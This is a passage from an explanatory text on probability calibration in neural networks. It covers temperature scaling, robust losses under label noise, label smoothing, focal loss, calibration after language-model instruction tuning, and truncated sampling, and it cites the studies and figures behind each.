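
Guo and colleagues explained the overconfidence by the same mechanism as in the two-example model. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its log loss further by becoming more confident. They followed one ResNet through training on CIFAR-100. Its test error and test log loss both dropped when they reduced the step size after 250 passes through the data. Test log loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Getting the most accurate network therefore meant training long after its probabilities had started to get worse.

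ECE was higher in deeper and wider networks and in networks that used batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered ECE, and stronger weight decay kept improving calibration beyond the point where accuracy was best. We would expect this if growing logits cause the overconfidence, because in the two-example model a penalty on w means the loss reaches its minimum at a finite w. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation.

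Memorizing training data may not fully explain the overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work by Bai and colleagues showing that logistic regression is overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters.

Overconfidence also didn't make ResNet a worse forecaster than LeNet overall. Its test log loss on CIFAR-100 was 1.50, compared with 1.66 for LeNet.

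### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's logits by one positive number, T. In the two-example model, a logit of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993, and dividing it by 2.3 lowers the confidence to about 0.90. The division doesn't change the order of the logits, so the network gives the same answers as before.

Guo and colleagues chose the T that minimized log loss on images they had kept out of training. The network made mistakes on these images, so minimizing log loss on them could correct the overconfidence that log loss had helped to produce. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 and the log loss from 1.50 to 1.04.

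Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, failed on the same network. It adjusts about 10,000 numbers on CIFAR-100, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images to fit them. The correction fitted those images too closely, which raised the ECE to 0.255 and the log loss to 2.56. In October 2026, Roitman still called temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a classifier after training.

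### Newer classifiers and underconfidence

Later image classifiers are often underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older designs on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. The newer networks were worse calibrated because they were underconfident. ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, but *V-ECE* (2026) shows how to split a calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts that add up to the total.

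Temperature scaling works for underconfidence too, since a T below 1 raises confidence. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

Networks usually become more confident relative to their accuracy when test images differ from the training images. For the newer networks, this partly cancelled their underconfidence. Their ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of test photographs, than on the original test images, while the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary images could then make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues found that it raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted images.

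The researchers did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but they suggested it could come from the networks' design, pretraining on large image collections, or training techniques meant to prevent overfitting, such as label smoothing. When they fine-tuned networks on medical images, calibration error and classification error again rose and fell together, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They took this as a sign that the training method mattered more than the design. Classifiers of both generations normally train on log loss or a close variant, so the loss alone can't explain why the newer ones are underconfident.

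### Wrong labels in the training data

A network that confidently recognizes a cat in a photograph gets a large penalty if someone has labelled the photograph as a dog. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2021) describes training on data with such labelling errors as having two phases.

In the first phase, the network's predictions move towards the frequencies of the labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose there are ten classes and 40% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. The best prediction for an obvious cat is 60% cat and 4.4% for each other class. A network that learned these numbers would still choose "cat" every time, so its accuracy would not fall. It would be well calibrated for the faulty labels but badly underconfident about the true classes. Olmin and Lindsten prove that every strictly proper score,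 including log loss and the Brier score, has this effect.

In the second phase, a flexible network memorizes individual wrong labels. Olmin and Lindsten used log loss to train networks on images of handwritten digits, with up to half the labels corrupted. Within 500 passes through the training data, the networks fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, while their accuracy on correctly labelled test images declined. The unlimited penalty made the networks hedge only until they could avoid it by memorizing the labels.

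### Why mean absolute error resists wrong labels

Mean absolute error (MAE) adds up the absolute differences between the forecast and the outcome over all classes. It equals 2 − 2q, where q is the probability given to the labelled class, so it never exceeds 2. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that MAE resists wrong labels because of a symmetry, which is that with k classes, the MAEs for all k possible labels add up to 2k − 2, whatever the forecast.

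Let L be a model's expected MAE on correct labels, C the constant 2k − 2, and η the share of wrong labels, spread evenly over the other classes. The expected MAE on the faulty labels is

(1 − η)L + η(C − L)/(k − 1) = ηC/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1))L.

With ten classes and 60% of labels wrong, the expected loss on the noisy labels is 1.2 + L/3, where L is the expected loss on the correct labels. The wrong labels shrink the differences between models to a third but don't change which model is best. The proof works as long as the share of wrong labels, η, is below (k − 1)/k for k classes, or 90% for ten classes. It also requires the loss to add up to a constant over the possible labels, but log loss's sum grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero.

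This resistance sacrifices honest probabilities. MAE is, apart from its scale and sign, the scheme under which a forecaster who believed in a 60% chance of snow did best by claiming certainty. Olmin and Lindsten prove that no loss with this kind of robustness is strictly proper, and that for two classes the best report under MAE is always 0 or 1. Ghosh and colleagues state in a side argument that the true probabilities minimize MAE, but there they measure a prediction's distance from those probabilities rather than its expected loss over labels.

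Ghosh and colleagues tested three losses on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Squared error here is the sum form of the Brier score. The figures are accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Wrong training labels | Log loss | MAE | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| 30% | 56.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 53.3% | 52.6% |

On CIFAR-10, squared error resisted wrong labels about as well as MAE. But on a set of news stories with 60% of labels wrong, models trained with squared error were 40.8% accurate, compared with 46.7% for log loss and 63.6% for MAE. So capping the penalty doesn't guarantee resistance to wrong labels.

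MAE can also overfit. When Olmin and Lindsten started MAE training from a network already trained with log loss to fit the wrong labels, the network kept fitting them and reached a lower training MAE than networks started from random weights. They concluded that the randomly started networks had got stuck before they could memorize the wrong labels, so the proof about the best possible model doesn't fully explain MAE's success in practice.

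### Generalized cross-entropy

Getting stuck is a serious problem on harder tasks. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with correct labels. MAE reached a best accuracy of 38.3% in 2,000 passes through the data, while log loss reached 39.9% after seven. They proposed a loss between the two:

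(1 − qᵃ)/a,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. As a approaches 0, this becomes log loss, and at a = 1 it is 1 − q, which is half of MAE. The largest possible penalty is 1/a, or about 1.43 for the value of 0.7 that they used in most experiments.

The size of the gradient at the labelled class's logit is qᵃ(1 − q).

| Probability given to the labelled class | Log loss | Generalized, a = 0.7 | Half of MAE |
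|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

An untrained network with 100 classes gives the right class a probability of about 0.01, so MAE barely changes the network at first. Zhang and Sabuncu wrote that MAE treats all examples equally. Its slope with respect to the labelled class's probability is the same for every example, but *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) shows that MAE training gives the most weight to examples where that probability is near 0.5. A label that the network confidently rejects therefore has little influence on training, whether or not the label is correct.

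Zhang and Sabuncu then tested the losses with 40% label noise. They either spread the wrong labels evenly across the classes or changed labels from one particular class to another, such as from "deer" to "horse" in CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and type of wrong label | Log loss | MAE | Generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, spread evenly | 81.9% | 67.0% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100, spread evenly | 48.2% | 9.0% | 61.8% |
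| CIFAR-10, moved to similar classes | 80.1% | 45.5% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-100, moved to the next class | 42.7% | 8.2% | 47.2% |

Generalized cross-entropy was almost 14 percentage points more accurate than log loss on CIFAR-100 when label errors were spread evenly across classes, but more than three points less accurate on CIFAR-10 when images were mislabeled as similar classes. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the networks in the second case may have been confident in the wrong labels, and the loss can only discount labels to which the network assigns low probability. These figures come from the point in training with the best validation accuracy, so they leave out some of the damage that log loss does when training continues.

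The experiments measured accuracy, not calibration, but the effect on calibration can be worked out from the loss formula. The best probabilities to report under this loss are the true ones raised to the power 1/(1 − a) and rescaled to add up to 1. With a = 0.7 and the 40% noise from the cat example, the best report for "cat" is 99.8% instead of 60%, which almost undoes the effect of the wrong labels. But the same adjustment applies when the labels are correct and the outcome is uncertain, so if a yes-or-no task has a real 90% chance of "yes", the best report is 99.9%.

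### Squared error instead of log loss

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared squared error with log loss on 28 language, speech and vision tasks. They kept most of the settings that other researchers had tuned for log loss. Networks trained with squared error were at least as accurate on 22 of the tasks. On ImageNet, one network had an accuracy of 76.2% with squared error and 76.1% with log loss, but EfficientNet had 74.6% with squared error and 77.0% with log loss.

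Hui and Belkin applied squared error directly to a network's logits, with a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. They removed the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, because it seemed to get in the way of training. Their loss therefore differs from the Brier score, which applies squared error to probabilities. A logit can be any number, so the penalty has no upper limit. But the targets are finite, so the loss stops pushing the right logit up once it reaches its target. Hui and Belkin did not measure calibration.

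*Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) measured the calibration of networks trained with squared error by putting their logits through a softmax after training. Squared error gave a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than log loss on 26 of 32 tasks. On handwritten digits, the squared-error network had an accuracy of 97.7% and an ECE of 0.75. Most of that error comes from the conversion to probabilities. If the right logit is 1 and the other nine are 0, the softmax gives the right class a probability of e/(e + 9), or 0.23, so even a network that hits its targets exactly looks severely underconfident. With a target of 10 instead of 1, the probability would be 0.9996.

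On CIFAR-100, where Hui and colleagues used a target of 10, training with squared error gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127, compared with 0.179 for log loss, with almost equal accuracy. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) also reports smaller calibration errors with squared error, in small networks trained on synthetic data with a penalty on large weights.

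Hui and colleagues proposed combining the two losses in "squentropy", which is log loss plus the average squared logit of the wrong classes. On CIFAR-100, training with it gave an accuracy of 77.5%, slightly higher than with either loss alone, and an ECE of 0.109. The squared term keeps the wrong logits near zero, but log loss pushes the right logit up without limit, so confidence can still approach 1, though probably more slowly.

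## Label smoothing and the underconfidence it can cause

Log loss keeps pushing a network's confidence up because its target for the labelled class is a probability of exactly 1, which finite logits can't produce. Label smoothing keeps log loss but lowers that target. It takes a small share e of the probability, often 0.1, from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all K classes.

### Why confidence stops growing

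With K classes and a smoothing rate of ε, the labelled class has a target of 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other class has a target of ε/K. For ten classes and a rate of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The smoothed loss is the sum, over all classes, of the class's target times −ln of the probability the network gives that class. This equals the network's expected log loss if the correct class were drawn at random with the targets as probabilities. Since log loss is strictly proper, the smoothed loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the targets.

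A softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities. The best gap between the labelled class's logit and any other is therefore

ln((1 − e + e/K) / (e/K)) = ln(1 + K(1 − e)/e).

With e = 0.1, the gap is ln 91, or 4.5, for ten classes and 9.1 for a thousand.

The next table shows both losses for ten classes and a rate of 0.1, when the nine other classes share the remaining probability equally.

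| Probability given to the labelled class | Log loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1.03 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 1.44 |

Label smoothing adds a second unlimited penalty, for being too confident in the right answer, while the penalty for confident errors remains unlimited. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 99.9999% gets a worse smoothed loss than one that gives it 50%. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) shows that, for two classes, smoothing is the same as scaling down log loss and adding a penalty that grows as the logit moves away from zero in either direction.

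This second penalty makes the loss improper. If a label has a true probability of p, a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting (1 − e)p + e/K instead of p, where e is the smoothing rate and K is the number of classes. With ten classes and a rate of 0.1, a true 99% becomes 90.1%, so a network that learned its task perfectly would look underconfident by about nine percentage points.

Whether label smoothing helps calibration depends on how overconfident the network would be without it. In the earlier two-example model, which was right on 90% of new examples, plain log loss pushed confidence towards 100%. A smoothing rate of 0.1 would have stopped it at 95%, and a rate of 0.2 at 90%, which matches its accuracy. If the model had been right on 99% of new examples, both rates would have made it underconfident.

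### Better calibration with less information

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, mainly to improve accuracy. They worried that a network trained towards certainty would overfit. They also thought that large gaps between logits, combined with log loss's bounded gradient, would make the network slow to adapt. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, label smoothing lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

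Four years later, *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) measured how label smoothing affects calibration. The table gives the ECE of the paper's networks, including a translation model that predicts the next piece of a German sentence.

| Task | Log loss | Log loss with temperature scaling | Smoothing (rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 (0.05) |
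| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 (0.1) |
| English to German | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 (0.1) |

Smoothing removed most of the calibration error, though temperature scaling did slightly better each time. For translation, smoothing also raised the standard quality score, but the smoothed model had a worse log loss than the ordinary one at every temperature Müller and colleagues tried. Smoothing can improve ECE while worsening log loss because ECE measures calibration only for the top answer, while log loss also increases when a model moves probability from plausible words to thousands of implausible ones.

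Label smoothing is a crude form of hedging because it spreads probability evenly across the wrong classes. A network unsure about a photograph of a toy poodle should give most of the remaining probability to "miniature poodle" and almost none to the fish "tench", but smoothing sets the same target for both. Müller and colleagues plotted the networks' internal representations and found that, with smoothing, the representations of each class's training images formed a tight cluster, equally distant from the other classes. This removed much of the information about which other classes an image resembled.

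The loss of information showed up in distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". A teacher trained on handwritten digits without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. The first teacher used dropout, another method against overfitting, in place of smoothing, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of smoothing. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes how general the problem is. In its experiments on images and translation, smoothed teachers usually worked well, except when there were many classes or some classes had few examples.

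### Abstaining with a smoothed network

An underconfident network could decline to answer more often, which might seem safer. In selective classification, the system accepts a prediction only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. Coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and risk is the error rate among them.

If the confidence threshold stays fixed, label smoothing can make a system abstain for no good reason. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target for the right class is 0.9001, so a network that hit its targets would abstain on every image if the threshold were 95%. The operator can lower the threshold, but this works only if right answers still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

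In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that smoothing damages this ranking. They trained networks from scratch on ImageNet and on street scenes, changing only the smoothing rate. Smoothing slightly reduced errors when the networks had to answer almost everything, but increased them when the networks could abstain often. On ImageNet, when the error rate among answered images was limited to 1%, all the smoothed networks could answer almost none of the images.

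They also tested a network on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same objects, which it had not seen in training. They kept the most confident 10% of predictions, about 9,090.

| Training | Error rate on accepted photographs | Error rate on accepted sketches | Total accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.2% | 6.4% | 168 |
| Smoothing, rate 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 470 |
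| Smoothing, rate 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 774 |
| Smoothing, rate 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 905 |

This doesn't follow from the formula for the best report. A higher true probability p always gives a higher value of (1 − e)p + e/K, so a network that fitted every image perfectly would keep its ranking. Real networks fit some images better than others, and Xia and colleagues trace the damage to the badly fitted ones.

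They compare the smoothed gradient with the ordinary one. For the logit of the class that the network predicts, the difference is

e(p − 1/K),

where p is the true probability that the prediction is right. This is an extra downward push, and it is stronger when the prediction is more likely to be right. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes is equally confident about two images, but its prediction has a 95% chance of being right for the first and a 30% chance for the second. With a rate of 0.1, the extra push is 0.095 on the first image and 0.030 on the second. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence most where the network deserves to be confident, and leaves mistaken predictions relatively high in the ranking.

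Results on test images were consistent with this account. Among predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed network's wrong answers had larger top logits than its right ones, while the network trained on plain log loss showed little difference. Xia and colleagues could therefore undo much of the damage to the ranking after training. They divided each image's logits by a measure of the logits' overall size, then ranked images by the largest resulting value. This correction barely changed the ranking for networks trained without smoothing.

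### Focal loss

Focal loss is another variant of log loss that can cause underconfidence. It equals

−(1 − q)ᵞ ln q,

where q is the probability given to the labelled class and γ is a number that the engineer chooses. At γ = 0 it is ordinary log loss. Its designers intended it for object detection, where easy examples can swamp hard ones, and the factor (1 − q)ᵞ reduces the loss on examples that the network already gets right. The penalty still goes to infinity as q approaches zero.

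*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. On a yes-or-no question, the report that minimizes expected focal loss is closer to 50% than the true probability, unless the true probability is 0, 50% or 100%. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) gives the example of 100 identical cases, of which 80 are positive. With γ = 2, the best report is about 62%. The expected focal loss is 0.130 there and 0.213 at the true 80%, because focal loss's extra factor has removed most of the reward for raising the probability of the likelier answer. By the same formula, when the true probability is 99%, the best report is about 85%.

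With γ = 2, an honest forecaster thus has a reason to hedge. The unlimited penalty doesn't create that reason, because ordinary log loss has the same penalty and rewards honest forecasts.

Unlike label smoothing, focal loss is lowest at 100% confidence when the training labels leave no uncertainty, so training keeps raising the model's confidence, but eventually very slowly. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, derived the ratio of focal loss's gradient to log loss's. With γ = 3, the focal gradient is about 1.3 times as large when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, but only 0.4% as large when that probability is 0.9.

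They also compared four losses on several tasks. The table shows some of their ECE figures, with the best temperature in brackets (above 1 for an overconfident network, below 1 for an underconfident one). SST is a set of film-review sentences that the network labels as positive or negative.

| Dataset and network | Log loss | Brier score | Smoothing, 0.05 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
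| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.175 (2.1) | 0.065 (1.1) | 0.078 (1.1) | 0.051 (1.1) |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 0.032 (2.2) | 0.013 (1.0) | 0.043 (0.8) | 0.017 (0.9) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.153 (1.4) | 0.044 (0.9) | 0.152 (0.7) | 0.019 (1.0) |
| SST, Tree-LSTM | 0.074 (1.8) | 0.090 (2.5) | 0.048 (1.2) | 0.161 (0.5) |

On Tiny-ImageNet, label smoothing turned an overconfident network into an equally underconfident one, so the ECE stayed at about 0.15. According to the formula for a perfectly fitted network, a smoothing rate of 0.05 lowers confidence by at most five percentage points, which is too little to account for this change. On SST, focal loss made the network badly underconfident.

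Mukhoti and colleagues tested 11 combinations of dataset and network, and training with the Brier score gave a lower ECE than log loss on 10 of them. This is some of the most direct evidence that a bounded score can reduce overconfidence in image classifiers. However, the Brier score sometimes reduced accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, the network trained with it misclassified 53.2% of images, compared with 49.8% for log loss.

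Focal loss can improve calibration even though it is an improper loss. Komisarenko and Kull explain that it makes a network underconfident on its training data, and the usual drop in accuracy on new data then brings accuracy closer to confidence. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the size of the network and the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, the best γ was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. When they trained the 110-layer network on a tenth of the data, the best γ rose to 3. Larger networks and smaller datasets lead to more overconfidence, so the loss has to add more underconfidence to offset it.

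The cancellation is easy to overdo. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues combined focal loss with label smoothing, ECE rose sharply as γ increased. In a wider test, log loss gave better calibration than focal loss on most of the 30 datasets.

### Smoothing in language models

Early tests on language models also showed that smoothing can overcorrect. BERT and RoBERTa are models that engineers adapt to tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) reports that smoothing worsened their calibration on test data like their training data, but generally improved it on data from other sources, where plain log loss left them overconfident. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (2022) reports similar results.

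Chatbots go through instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good responses. At each step of a response, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, which may contain more than 100,000 tokens. Log loss scores the probability it gave to the right one. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that instruction tuning made several openly available models overconfident on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

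They then tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing at a rate of 0.1. These are the MMLU results for two of the datasets.

| Model and tuning data | Accuracy, log loss | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, log loss | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 57.9% | 59.0% | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 63.8% | 63.6% | 0.113 | 0.073 |
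| Gemma2-2B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.2% | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu3 | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Llama3-8B, Tulu3 | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu3 | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in every comparison, including those on two other multiple-choice tests, and accuracy hardly changed. The paper gives identical figures for Mistral and Gemma on one of those two tests after tuning on Alpaca, which may be a copying error.

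Huang and colleagues tentatively suggest that instruction tuning harms calibration by making a model's internal features less varied. Other studies had found that fine-tuning has this effect, and earlier work had derived an upper bound on calibration error for unfamiliar data that falls as features become more varied. Huang and colleagues also suggest that label smoothing helps preserve the variety, though their calibration results don't test this directly.

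#### Why smoothing helps some models less

Among Llama 3 models tuned on the same data, smoothing clearly helped the 8-billion-parameter model but helped the 3-billion and 1-billion versions much less. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' hidden size, D, which is how many numbers the last layer receives for each token. The last layer multiplies these numbers by its weights to produce the logits. If these numbers and the weights are bounded, the total size of the logits can't exceed a constant times √D. A small hidden size therefore limits how far one logit can rise above the others. A larger vocabulary adds more competing tokens, so the same gap between logits gives less confidence.

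Suppose the constant is 0.25 and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. With a hidden size of 4,096, the largest gap is 16, and the model's confidence can reach 98.6%. With a hidden size of 2,048, the largest gap is 11.3, and confidence can't exceed 39%. A model limited to such low confidence has little overconfidence for smoothing to remove, and smoothing can only worsen any underconfidence.

The constant in this example is invented, and real models can have larger weights, so the theory doesn't show that small models reach such a ceiling. Gemma2-2B is also hard to reconcile with the theory. The model has a hidden size of only 2,304 and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, yet it became the most overconfident of the three on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to softcapping, a feature of Gemma 2 that they say lets small models become overconfident.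 But softcapping shrinks large logits, which by their formula should make overconfidence harder.

#### Languages missing from the tuning data

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how tuning affects models in languages missing from the tuning data. They used two existing sets of exam questions, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, tuning raised the models' confidence without changing their accuracy.

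Averaged over the 42 languages, tuning Gemma2-2B on the OpenHermes dataset raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 37.2%, but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.051 to 0.317. With label smoothing, accuracy was 37.0% and ECE was 0.044. Although the smoothing applied only to the tuning data, it limited overconfidence even in languages the tuning had not covered.

Smoothing helped less on the 29-language set, whose questions have up to ten possible answers. After the same tuning, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ECE only from 0.159 to 0.153. Tuning did not always harm calibration, however. On the same set, tuning Mistral-7B on OpenHermes without smoothing lowered its ECE from 0.150 to 0.132.

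#### Facts the model already knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found a more specific cause of overconfidence, which is fine-tuning a model on questions it can already answer. They sorted training questions by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on equal-sized mixtures of known and unknown questions. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose. Even a mixture with one known question for every four unknown ones gave worse calibration than unknown questions alone.

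The reason is similar to what happened to the image classifiers of 2017. On known questions, the model's test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps, but training with log loss kept raising its confidence. Its average confidence ended up above 85% on both right and wrong answers. On unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues therefore kept all the questions and applied smoothing, or a similar penalty on confidence, only to those the model already seemed to know. They treated a question as known if its log loss during training fell below a cutoff, which they regularly reset using a separate set of questions.

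On multiple-choice tasks, this selective method gave Llama3-8B an average ECE 65% lower than ordinary fine-tuning and 56% lower than temperature scaling, with about the same accuracy. The extra penalty didn't weaken the model's learning of new answers, because it applied only where further training on log loss would have improved the model little.

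## Next-token prediction and the probability kept for unlikely words

Before instruction tuning, a language model is pretrained to predict each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it, nearly always with log loss. A sentence can continue in many ways, and the model usually sees each training text only once or a few times, so the unlimited penalty makes it keep a little probability for a great many words that hardly ever come next. An image classifier can push its confidence towards 100% because each training picture has one label, which it sees many times.

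### Why a trained model rules out almost no word

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log loss is the sum of the tokens' log losses. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the phrase has a probability of 0.01 and a log loss of 4.6. If the model gives zero probability to even one word that occurs in a text, the log loss is infinite for that text and for any collection that contains it.

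Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that a model can avoid the unlimited penalty either by working out exactly which words are impossible in each context, which is very hard, or by hedging and giving every word some probability. Engineers used to add this hedge by hand to n-gram models, which predict a word by counting what followed the same few words in the training text. Those counts give zero probability to most continuations, so engineers mixed in a little probability for every word, which they called smoothing. A neural network trained on log loss learns to do something similar.

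Suppose that 1% of the time, a certain phrase is followed by a word the model can't foresee. Both expected log loss and the expected Brier score are lowest if the model keeps exactly 1% of its probability for such words. If it keeps 2%, its expected log loss for predicting whether the next word is a foreseen one rises by only 0.003. If it keeps nothing, its expected log loss is infinite. The expected Brier score rises by 0.0001 in either case. Under log loss, a model that has to guess how much probability to keep for unforeseen words does better to guess high.

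### What the tail does to generated text

A chatbot writes by drawing one token at a time from the model's probabilities, so even a small probability of unsuitable words at each step matters in a long text. If that probability is 2%, a 100-word text has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing none, and a 500-word text has a chance of about 1 in 24,000. Yet taking that 2% from the suitable words adds only 0.02 per word to the log loss on good text.

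One bad word can also spoil the text that follows. Hewitt and colleagues generated text from a smoothed n-gram model that predicted each word from the previous four. Once the model drew a word from the smoothing, the latest words formed a sequence that was missing from its counts, so only the smoothing determined the next word, and the output became gibberish.

Most systems handle unlikely words with truncated sampling, which sets the probability of some words to zero before each draw and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely words. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p, such as 0.95. Hewitt and colleagues explain why this works by treating the model's forecast as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform smoothing distribution. Truncation is an attempt to remove the smoothing by estimating which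 words have nonzero probability under the true distribution.

If smoothing spreads 2% of the probability evenly over 50,000 words, each word gets 0.0000004. A cutoff of 0.0009 removes words that have only this probability and keeps a word whose true probability is 0.001. It also removes words whose true probability is 0.0001, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation may stop models from mentioning rare names and topics.

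Top-p sampling can exclude too many plausible words. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling at 0.95 excluded every other next word. Hewitt and colleagues proposed eta-sampling, which removes a word only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold of around 0.0009 and a second threshold that falls as the number of plausible next words grows. Thousands of words can therefore still follow an opening such as "The".

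In tests on GPT-2 models, eta-sampling matched top-p on an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. The medium-sized model scored 0.92 out of 1 with either method and 0.37 with plain sampling. People comparing the endings of long documents preferred eta-sampling to top-p by 53% to 40%. When a prompt ended in a repeated phrase, GPT-2 large kept repeating it 47% of the time with top-p and 26% with eta-sampling.

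The mixture is an idealization. It assumes that smoothing is weaker where many words are plausible, which Hewitt and colleagues call tenuous. But it explains why engineers train a model with its full distribution and generate text from a truncated one. A truncated model would have infinite log loss on any text containing a word it had cut.

### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

Truncated sampling leaves training unchanged, but Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, changed the training loss because log loss also makes a model reproduce the faults in its training text. They checked 300 headlines by hand from Gigaword, a dataset of news articles and their headlines, and found that 35% contained details missing from the text the model had to summarize, such as "Thursday". To give such headlines a reasonable probability, a model has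 to invent days of the week for other articles too. The headlines with unsupported details had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, and made up over 80% of those with a loss above 40.

As an alternative, Kang and Hashimoto considered total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and never exceeds 1. If a model matches 90% of the human headlines perfectly and gives the other 10% zero probability, the distance is 0.1, but the log loss is infinite. The distance also measures how well an ideal judge could tell the model's headlines from human ones. At a distance of 0.1, the judge would be right 55% of the time.

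Total variation is hard to minimize directly, so Kang and Hashimoto used loss truncation, which is log loss with the worst examples removed. Training starts with ordinary log loss, because early losses don't show which examples are faulty. After that, the fraction c of examples with the highest loss is dropped. Kang and Hashimoto proved that the squared total variation distance is at most half the model's excess log loss on the remaining data, plus 2c + c². In effect, loss truncation puts a moving cap on log loss, since an example above the cutoff no longer affects the model.

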